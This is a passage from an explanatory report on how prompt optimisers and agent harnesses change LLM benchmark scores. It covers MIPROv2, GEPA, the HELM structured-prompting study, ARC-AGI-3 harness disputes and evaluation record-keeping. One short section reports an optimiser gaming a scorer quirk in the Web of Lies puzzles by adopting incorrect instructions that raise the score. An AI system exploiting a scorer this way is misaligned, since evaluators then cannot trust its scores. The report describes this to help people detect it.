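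The software still has to choose a combination. Ten instructions and ten example sets make 100 combinations, and testing each on 300 validation questions would take 30,000 calls. MIPROv2 instead scores each combination it tries on a small random batch and uses the results to decide what to try next. It sorts past trials into good ones and the rest, and favours the combination v with the highest ratio

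ℓ(v) / g(v)

where ℓ is an estimate of how common v's choices are among the good trials, and g among the others. If an instruction appears in 30% of the good trials and 10% of the others, its ratio is 3. Every few trials, the software runs the leading combinations on the whole validation set, because a lucky batch may have put them ahead. It returns the best combination from these full runs.

In tests on the small model Llama-3-8B, examples usually helped more than instructions. On a heart disease test, the unoptimised program scored 26.8%, optimised instructions 25.8% and optimised examples 79.2%. Instructions mattered more when a task had rules that a few examples could not convey. In one such task, the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. Examples raised the score from 6% to 10.4%, instructions to 14.6%, and both together to 23.3%.

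MIPROv2 learns from a trial only how high it scored. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, also uses the record of what happened, including the model's reasoning and any error messages. One round has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run it on a few training questions and collect the replies, scores and written feedback.
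3. Have a language model work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few questions. If it beats the old one, add it to the pool and score it on all the validation questions.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. In step 1, however, it chooses prompts in proportion to the number of validation questions on which they score highest. If prompt A solves three of four questions and prompt B solves only the fourth, GEPA works on A three quarters of the time and on B one quarter, in case B contains a trick that A lacks. It discards a prompt only if another does at least as well on every question and better on some. On four tests with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always refining the prompt with the best average.

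A GEPA prompt can be much more informative than the prompt it started from. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The starting prompt for the second search was one line naming the input and output fields. GEPA turned it into a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search finds the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

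Across six tests, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2 raised the same averages to 47.8 and 58.7, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's score on AIME 2025 from 27.3% to 20.0%, although that test has only 30 questions. These results come from Agrawal and colleagues, who developed GEPA, and other teams' results have been more mixed.

### Optimised prompts on the HELM leaderboard

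HELM deliberately gives every model the same generic prompt. In *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) connected HELM to DSPy to measure how much the shared prompt affects scores. The first version, from November 2025, covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. A later revision covered six models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The seven benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical tests.

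The study compared five prompting methods. The baseline was HELM's prompt without examples or reasoning. "Structure" put the same instruction into DSPy's layout, which names the input and output fields, and "chain of thought" added a field for reasoning before the answer. The other two were bootstrapped examples and MIPROv2.

| Method | Mean accuracy, four models | Mean accuracy, six models |
|---|---|---|
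| HELM baseline | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| Structure | 64.9% | 61.4% |
| Chain of thought | 68.5% | 66.2% |
| Optimisers | 68.6% | 66.3% |

In the revision, structure added 0.9 points, chain of thought added 4.8, and prompt search added 0.1 in total. The largest gains came on tests that involve calculation. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical values computed from patient notes, chain of thought raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 35.3%. On HeadQA, a test of medical knowledge, it raised the same model's score only from 91.2% to 92.2%.

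MIPROv2 still wrote an elaborate prompt for MedCalc-Bench, which placed the model in a busy emergency room and warned that "the patient's life may depend on your accuracy". The masterful translator in Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 prompt served a similar purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.7% with MIPROv2's prompt, slightly less than with chain of thought alone.

Aali and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this insensitivity. Let m be the gap in probability between a model's most likely and second most likely answers. A new prompt can change the top answer only if it moves at least m/2 of the probability. If the two answers are at 70% and 20%, for instance, the prompt must move at least 25 percentage points. They also show that a prompt cannot change the distribution of answers more than it changes the distribution of reasoning paths. If chain of thought makes m large, small changes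 to the prompt will seldom change the top answer.

The inequality holds, but the study did not measure whether chain of thought makes m larger. The argument also averages over many reasoning paths, whereas the tests produced only one path per question, by running each question once at temperature 0. The argument is a plausible explanation for the flat scores, but the scores are better evidence than the derivation.

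### How firm are the new rankings?

Aali and colleagues call a model's best score across the methods its "ceiling". Replacing baseline scores with ceilings changed the ranking on three of seven benchmarks in the paper's first version and on five of seven in the revision. The three changes from the first version appear below, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Models | Baseline | Ceiling |
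|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini | 77.1% ± 3.1 | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% ± 2.7 | 80.6% ± 2.5 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% ± 2.3 | 84.2% ± 2.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 81.1% ± 2.5 | 90.7% ± 1.8 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3-mini | 34.0% ± 3.0 | 34.7% ± 3.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% ± 2.5 | 35.3% ± 3.0 |

On MMLU-Pro, the intervals overlap both before and after optimisation, so the two models may be equal. On GSM8K, an uncertain lead for Gemini became a clear one for GPT-4o. On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini's 13-point lead over Claude became a tie, so a buyer who saw only the baseline would have thought Claude much worse at medical calculations. Comparing the models question by question might separate them better than these intervals do, but in these results one model clearly overtakes another only on GSM8K.

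All three reversals also appear when every model gets the same zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o scores 90.7% with that prompt and Gemini scores 83.1%. The study is therefore better evidence for letting models reason before they answer than for optimising a separate prompt for each one.

The ceiling also uses whichever method scored best on the test itself, which favours lucky results. In the first version, always using chain of thought raises the mean by 3.9 points, while choosing the best method for each model and benchmark raises it by 4.8. The extra 0.9 points combines real differences between prompts with chance, and the two cannot be separated because each prompt was run only once.

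Some searches used very little data. MMLU-Pro had 35 training questions and 35 validation questions, so each validation question was worth almost three points, and a score of 75% had a standard error of about seven points. The optimisers ran for 13 to 16 trials, so a prompt could easily score highest by luck. One optimiser cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%, so the optimised prompt understated the model's ability more than the plain prompt did. Sadjoli and colleagues had also found that some searches returned a worse prompt.

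Aali and colleagues also report that structured prompting lowers the standard deviation of a model's scores across the seven benchmarks, which they treat as greater robustness. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it fell from 22.6 to 18.8 points. This standard deviation mainly reflects how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. It falls when the lowest score, on MedCalc-Bench, rises, even if every score is as uncertain as before.

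The study limited outputs to 200 tokens, which could have affected the comparison. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, used the same limit with Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA. They gave each search up to 500 calls and ran it three times. The starting prompt asked for only a JSON object, but the optimised prompts led the model to reason first, and many replies reached the limit before giving the answer. Han and Kim then reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. TextGrad, the third optimiser in the table, improves prompts through written criticism.

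| Prompt | Score, 200 tokens | Replies with no readable answer | Score, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 19.3% | 0.7% | 19.3% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 27.5% | 62.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 13.9% | 54.9% |

When the limit rose to 1,024 tokens, no reply was unreadable and MIPROv2 went from last to first among the optimisers. The optimisers had again found prompts that elicited reasoning, even though the prompts still told the model to write only JSON. Truncation may also have lowered some of the scores in the Stanford study. A designer comparing optimisers should check how many replies end at the limit before looking at the scores.

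### Do optimisers help models that already reason?

If much of the gain comes from making a model reason, a model that reasons anyway has less to gain. In the first version of the Stanford study, o3-mini averaged 70.9% with HELM's prompt and 73.2% with structure alone. It scored slightly lower with chain of thought or either optimiser than with structure alone. On GPQA, structure alone raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6%.

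*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that prompt optimisation seldom helps with hard mathematics. The paper tested GEPA on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2025 with the starting prompt and 46.9% with GEPA's. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, GEPA raised the score from 35.0% to 39.1%. Agrawal and colleagues, however, found AIME gains of 4.7 points for Qwen3 8B and 10 for GPT-4.1 mini.

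Gao and colleagues explain the difference between their tests by splitting up the variance of the scores that a search observes. With K questions and M attempts at each, it is roughly

observed variance between prompts = p(1 − p) / (K × M) + true variance between prompts

where p is the chance of success, and p(1 − p) is averaged over questions. The first term is luck in the model's replies. With 30 questions, one attempt at each and even odds of success, it amounts to a standard deviation of about nine points. A search can hardly notice that one prompt is truly two points better than another. On IFBench, the prompts differed by more than the luck, so the search could tell which were better.

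Using more questions reduces the effect of luck on scores, but Gao and colleagues found that it also made the prompts' true averages more alike, because different mathematics problems favoured different prompts. Their method, p1, keeps only the few training questions on which prompts' scores differ most. Training on two AIME problems from 2024 raised the 2025 score by 7 points to 54.0%, but this was the best result from several selected subsets. Another pair raised the score to 50.1%, and one single-problem run lowered it to 45.0%. For Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, the best gain was 1.4 points, and on IFBench p1 did worse than GEPA.

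The winning p1 prompt instructed the model to write down its unedited thoughts, including dead ends and doubts. It was, in effect, a more detailed version of "Let's think step by step". The example GEPA prompt that Gao and colleagues printed contained facts about one kind of geometry problem, apparently picked up from the training questions.

Newer models can still gain a lot from an optimised prompt on tasks that depend on information or conventions they cannot work out. GoEmotions consists of comments that people have labelled with emotions, and the boundaries between labels depend partly on the labellers' habits. *FLARE* (2026) reports that GEPA raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on this test from 38.0 to 43.6, and that the paper's own optimiser raised it from 37.5 to 52.7. Both results use the best of several validation-set sizes, so they somewhat overstate the gains, but a gain of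 15 points is much larger than the spread between runs. The pattern resembles DeepSeek-R1's gain from examples of star ratings.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight models using chess puzzles. The models included the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 31.7% of the puzzles with a one-sentence instruction. Optimisation raised scores for some combinations of optimiser and model, left others unchanged and lowered the rest, which changed the ranking of the models. MIPROv2 often scored below the starting prompt. Scores could also improve for reasons unrelated to chess. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gave an illegal move 9% of the time although the prompt listed every legal one, and Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting can cause such errors.

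### What the search and the longer prompts cost

The cost of testing one model on one benchmark is

total cost = search cost + runs × questions × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

with token counts per question and prices per token. The search happens once, but the optimised prompt makes every later run more expensive. In the Stanford study, chain of thought added 164 tokens to HELM's prompt, mostly because of DSPy's layout. MIPROv2's prompts, which contain up to three solved examples, added 1,816. Each optimisation cost less than $10.

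The example below uses a test of 1,000 questions and the prices that Lesort and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. HELM's prompt, including the question, takes 400 tokens. A direct answer takes 10 tokens and a short chain of thought takes 200. A long reply takes 1,529 tokens, Luna's average on the chess puzzles. Where there is a search, the last column includes its $10 cost.

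| Set-up | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one run | Total for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 10 | $0.09 | $9 |
| Chain of thought | 564 | 200 | $0.35 | $35 |
| MIPROv2 | 2,216 | 200 | $0.68 | $78 |
| Chain of thought, long replies | 564 | 1,529 | $1.95 | $195 |
| MIPROv2, long replies | 2,216 | 1,529 | $2.28 | $238 |

For a single run with short replies, the search and MIPROv2's prompt together cost $10.68, about 30 times as much as chain of thought. In the Stanford study, MIPROv2 scored a tenth of a point higher than chain of thought on average. The cost is small for one model, but a leaderboard with 20 models and seven benchmarks needs 140 searches, or up to $1,400 at $10 each, and each new model adds seven more searches.

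When replies are long, the solved examples add only 17% to the cost of a run, because output accounts for 94% of the chain-of-thought run's cost. The Stanford study's cost comparison counts only prompt tokens and caps the output, so it leaves out the main expense of a reasoning model. It is still a fair guide to the relative cost of prompts for models that answer briefly.

Long replies also raise the cost of the search, since every trial produces them. Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA runs on Qwen3 8B used an average of 3,936 rollouts, each of which is one attempt at one question. If each rollout takes one call, a search of that size costs about $8 with Luna, which averages $1.92 per thousand calls, and about $36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, for which Lesort and colleagues measured $9.16 per thousand. These figures exclude the calls that rewrite the prompt. GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidate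 prompts on validation questions, so a smaller validation set is the easiest way to save money, but it makes the choice of prompt less reliable.

### Overfitting to the questions and the scorer

A prompt search tends to find prompts that suit the questions it uses. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised an agent's score on 24 validation tasks from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 new tasks, the optimised prompt was still clearly better than the original, but the gain was 0.079, about two fifths as much.

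The effect is larger if the search includes the test questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) optimised a prompt for GPT-5 on a set of legal questions about hearsay evidence. With the 64 test questions held out, the model went from 44 right answers to 47. When the optimiser received those questions as feedback, the model got 61 right. A prompt can hold a lot of text, and feedback often includes the correct answer, so an optimiser can write what it learns from individual questions into the prompt.

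More flexible searches can overfit more. On Iris, a flower classification task, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' MIPRO scored 98.4% on the training questions and 88.6% on the test questions. Random search over examples scored lower on the training questions (95.2%) but higher on the test questions (94.1%).

An optimiser can also adapt to a quirk of the task or the scorer. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examined a successful prompt for Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The scorer gave no credit for the answer "unknown", and the optimiser adopted instructions that were incorrect but raised the score. A held-out test set from the same benchmark has the same quirk and will not expose the problem, so someone has to read the winning prompt to find it.

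The prompt may suit the task more than the model. When Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B and used them on GPT-4.1 mini, the larger model's average rose by 9.0 points. Prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it by 12.2, so about three quarters of the gain came without a separate search. However, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found, across several optimisers, models and benchmarks, that a prompt's advantage on one benchmark often failed to carry over to another, including when the model also changed. A designer can cheaply check whether prompts transfer between models by running each model's optimised prompt on the others.

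### Setting a fair search budget

The model that writes the prompts can also affect the score. If each model optimises its own prompt, its score depends on both how well it answers questions and how well it improves prompts. Krazius and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both jobs on six tests, and it averaged about 74% with the optimised prompts, no better than its 74.5% with the original ones. A stronger model might have written better prompts for it.

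Lesort and colleagues instead had Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest chess solver they tested, propose all the changes. Using the same proposer for every model is the better default for a leaderboard. It could still favour models that respond well to Gemini's style of writing, so a designer should repeat part of the test with a proposer from another company. The source of the solved examples also matters. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had GPT-4o produce them for two of the harder tasks, so the prompts for Llama-3-8B contained a stronger model's reasoning.

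Designers also have to decide what counts as the same budget. Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser at its recommended settings, which shows what a user would get by default but gives some methods more computation than others. Han and Kim's limit of 500 calls to the tested model is more even, but the price of a call varies between models. On the chess puzzles, 500 calls cost about $0.96 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.08 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, so with equal money Flash Lite would get 11 times as many tries. For comparing abilities, equal calls and the same training and validation questions seem fairer, with the dollar cost printed beside the score.

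A leaderboard should average several prompt searches per model, as Opsahl-Ong and colleagues did with five runs of each method, because scores can vary widely between searches. In *FLARE*, GPT-5-Chat's scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across repeated GEPA runs, compared with 0.3 before optimisation. Two teams following the same protocol could easily get scores five points apart. A leaderboard that reports the best run instead should select it on validation questions and give every model the same number of runs.

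The original prompt should stay among the candidates, so that a search can end without changing it. The results table should include the original prompt's score and the number of prompts tried, so that readers can compare the gain with what chance would produce. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) made this comparison for 36 prompts on CivilComments, a test of toxic-comment detection. The best prompt improved the score by 0.019, but the best of 36 equally good prompts would have gained 0.027 by chance.

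## Should all models share one set-up, or should each be tested at its best?

A shared prompt can hide what a model can do, but searching for the best prompt for each model costs money and can make the scores depend partly on luck. The same choice now applies to the whole harness, which affects scores more when a task takes hundreds of steps. Two reasonable harnesses can give the same model scores tens of points apart.

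### The case for a common set-up

If every model gets the same prompt, tools and limits, only the model differs between rows of a leaderboard. If the harness differs too, readers can't tell how much of a higher score comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

Another reason HELM gives every model the same generic prompt is to encourage developers to work towards models that respond reliably to direct requests in ordinary language, without "model-specific incantations". A benchmark that finds the right incantation for each model removes developers' reason to make incantations unnecessary. This argument is strongest for chatbots, whose users write their own requests, and weaker for a firm that writes one prompt and runs it a million times.

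A common set-up also guards against unequal effort. For instance, Google's voting method for Gemini Ultra helped that model far more than it helped GPT-4.

### The case for adapting the set-up to the model

People mostly use models inside products whose developers have fitted the harness to the model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that developers also train models together with particular harnesses, so an interface that looks neutral may suit one company's models better than another's. They collected cases in which the same model scored very differently in two harnesses. In the first test in the table, agents try to reproduce published research, and in the other two they work on software.

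| Test | Model | Weaker harness | Stronger harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hard tasks | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4 | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| SWE-Bench Mobile | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 12% |

The sixfold difference in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the difference between one task and six in a test of 50. A better-controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks changed only a set of harness settings, which raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

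Harnesses can also differ in running time and cost. In another case that Gertler and colleagues cite, a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken computer game. The same model in a harness with several agents took six hours and $200 and produced a working one. A leaderboard that showed only each model's best result would compare budgets as well as models.

The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always grading every model the same way, but allows the way models produce their answers to vary if the aim is to find out what each is capable of. A prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. In the notation used earlier, J stays fixed and P may change with M.

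### ARC-AGI-3's launch rules

Both arguments came up in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, chooses one of a few actions and sees what happens.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test in March, divides the test's games into three sets. The 25 public games show people the format. The 55 semi-private games test commercial models through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model. The 55 fully private games are for a competition. The public games are easier, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable.

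For each level that a model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and a is the number the model took. If people needed 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third, so a model has to remember what it learned early on to do well.

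Every model got the same short system prompt and no tools. The prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest was a request for the next action and a note that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize described this as using no harness, meaning no software prepared for the games. The software that sent each frame and kept the history was still a harness in the wider sense of the word, and its details mattered a great deal.

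On the semi-private set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

ARC Prize wanted to know how models deal with problems that nobody has prepared them for, and it thought that scores from custom harnesses would instead reflect the intelligence of the people who designed the harnesses. To show how easy the public games are to beat with preparation, it released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying a person's moves.

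ARC Prize also hired researchers to build more general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without one. The organization concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

Two games are a small sample, and the TR87 result also supports the other side. If the harness mostly let Opus 4.6 use abilities it already had, the 0% score missed nearly all of them. If the harness contained the strategy, the 97.1% is largely its designers' work. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two scores alone.

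ARC Prize also concluded that the API format was not holding models back, because Opus 4.6 could win through it. This was hasty, since a model that succeeds with help despite an awkward interface may still lose many points to that interface without help.

A common harness also can't remove an advantage a model gained in training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, even though the prompt had not mentioned the code. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

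### What two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set and 13.3% on its public set with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of this poor result to how the harness handled memory.

After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Suppose Sol used a thousand tokens to work out that a blue tile opens a door. On the next turn, it could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but unless it had written the conclusion in a note, it had to work it out again.

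The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. One level in a public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model that took as many actions as a person would lose the start of the level before finishing it.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history. The second, compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the start of it. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness.

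OpenAI ran this test on one of its own models and reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so it's unclear which had the larger effect. But neither setting contains information about the games, and the fall in output tokens is what one would expect if Sol no longer had to work out each game afresh on every turn. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set, so 38.3% looks better against that estimate than against the nominal human score of 100%.

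The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison probably mixes the public and semi-private sets of games. Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, and its 30.2% is about four times Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private set. If the new settings raised Sol's semi-private score by the same proportion as its public score, it would reach about 22%, still behind Opus 5. The proportion might not hold, but the published figures don't show that Sol won.

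### Which adaptations are fair?

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, responded that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. General API settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but accepted this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

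By this standard, retained reasoning and compaction are permitted, but Schema is not. Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It is a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public set in three set-ups.

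| Set-up | Sol's public score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | ARC Prize |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Schema | 95.4% | Schema's developers |

Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with Sol at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. This favours lucky runs, but luck could hardly explain a 57-point lead over OpenAI's set-up. Anyone who tests every model at its best, with no limits on the harness, would have to report 95.4% for Sol.

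Chollet's line is easy to apply to a harness that replays human moves and harder to apply to Schema. Writing down a hypothesis and testing it is good general practice, and Schema seems to be off limits mainly because its developers built it for this benchmark. A company could also add a general API feature to raise its score on a famous benchmark, and outsiders would struggle to prove the motive.

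*ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up in the models or their APIs. Chain of thought started as a prompting method, and OpenAI later built it into o1. If that keeps happening, Chollet's rule mostly determines when a technique starts counting towards the official score.

People also disagreed about whether the official harness treated companies equally. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize may have used an older style of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If Claude kept its reasoning between moves and Sol did not, the two models had different set-ups even though they had the same prompt.

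### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the common set-up, the standard harness, as letting a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. All the scores below are from the semi-private set, and costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

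| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

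Fitting the set-up to the model usually costs extra, but Astra's best score with the adapter cost about $7,000 less than its best score with the standard harness. Across all runs on public and semi-private games, the adapter was also about 3.7 times faster.

With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on the effort setting, and Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it works in private reasoning, which the harness discards. With the adapter, which keeps the private reasoning, every effort setting scored above 96%.

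Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, though. Both models had retained reasoning and compaction, but Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. The adapter let Astra show an ability that Sol did not show even with similar help.

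ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to handle. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

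### How the ranking depends on the policy

By November, the choice of policy decided which company's model came first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the provider adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for Astra on the standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). He gave 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same harness in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). These are presumably semi-private scores, since ARC Prize's launch rules keep public scores off the official leaderboard.

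On the common set-up, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points. On a leaderboard of best scores, GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with 100%, and Fable 5.2 could at most tie with it. A leaderboard that carelessly mixed the two policies would put September's GPT-6 Astra, at 99.9%, about 21 points above Fable 5.2, at 79%, even though Fable 5.2 beats that model by about 16 points on the common set-up.

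Fable's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is also uncertain. If each score is an average over 55 games, its standard error could be as high as 5 or 6 points, so a different selection of games might put Astra ahead.

The ARC-AGI-3 competition has another policy. Entrants build systems specially for the test, and the winning solutions have to run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, but under the launch rules the competition uses the fully private games, so the two scores are hard to compare.

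A benchmark designer can choose among three reporting policies.

| Policy | What a reader can conclude | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Common set-up only | Which model does better through that interface | Whether a low score comes from the model or from a poor fit with the interface |
| Best set-up only | A level that each model can reach with good engineering around it | How much of the score comes from the model, and whether all the models got the same effort and money |
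| Both, with cost | How much each model depends on its set-up, and what the better result costs | Which score applies to a product that resembles neither set-up |

For a public leaderboard, the best policy is to report each model's score under the shared set-up and its score under its own best set-up, along with the cost of each. The Astra results reported this way show readers that Astra needs its reasoning preserved, that preserving it saves money, and that Fable 5.2 works better than Astra without special treatment. Readers given only one column would miss at least one of these facts.

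The main objection is the expense, since the 12 runs in the Astra table cost about $359,000 in total. A designer with less money could run every model on the common set-up and use the provider's settings only on a random sample of the tasks. If the two scores on the sample differ by only a point or two, a second full run is probably not worth the money.

A designer who can use only one policy should choose it based on the purpose of the test, as with prompts. A test meant to find the limits of a model's ability also needs rules like Chollet's to exclude harnesses that contain the answers.

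### What to record so that others can repeat a score

AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, includes both comparability and performance optimisation (its term for elicitation) among its design principles, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University. The draft recommends documenting the evaluation settings and publishing results for individual questions along with the averages. It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft identifies internet access as an especially important setting, because a model can use it to look up the answers.

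The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which a developer can identify and work around, while the other fails different tasks on every run. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times.

AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network's July document still linked to the draft, and the newest items from the NIST centre that wrote it do not include a final version. One of these items, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced a new draft in November numbered SP 2400-801, so a final AI 800-2 could appear under a different number.

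The international network gives a more detailed list of what to keep. Testers should record the model's version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the settings for output and scoring. They should keep full logs from the model and from any model that graded its replies. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected, so that readers can judge how hard they searched.

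The serving company matters because two companies can run the same open model with different context limits, or one may store the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Even at temperature zero, replies can vary with how a server groups requests. The network therefore advises testers to try a few questions and compare the results with published scores before paying for a full run.

To avoid choosing settings based on the test questions, the network suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they would be a poor choice for a small benchmark. If ARC Prize had divided its 80 public and semi-private games this way, the final score would be based on only 16 to 24 games.

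That document mostly leaves out tests of agents. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record for these tests, with the harness divided into eight components. The last column below shows what a tester might write for an imaginary run on a puzzle game.

| Component | What it controls | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up a task and when it stops | One move per turn; stop at five times the human number of actions |
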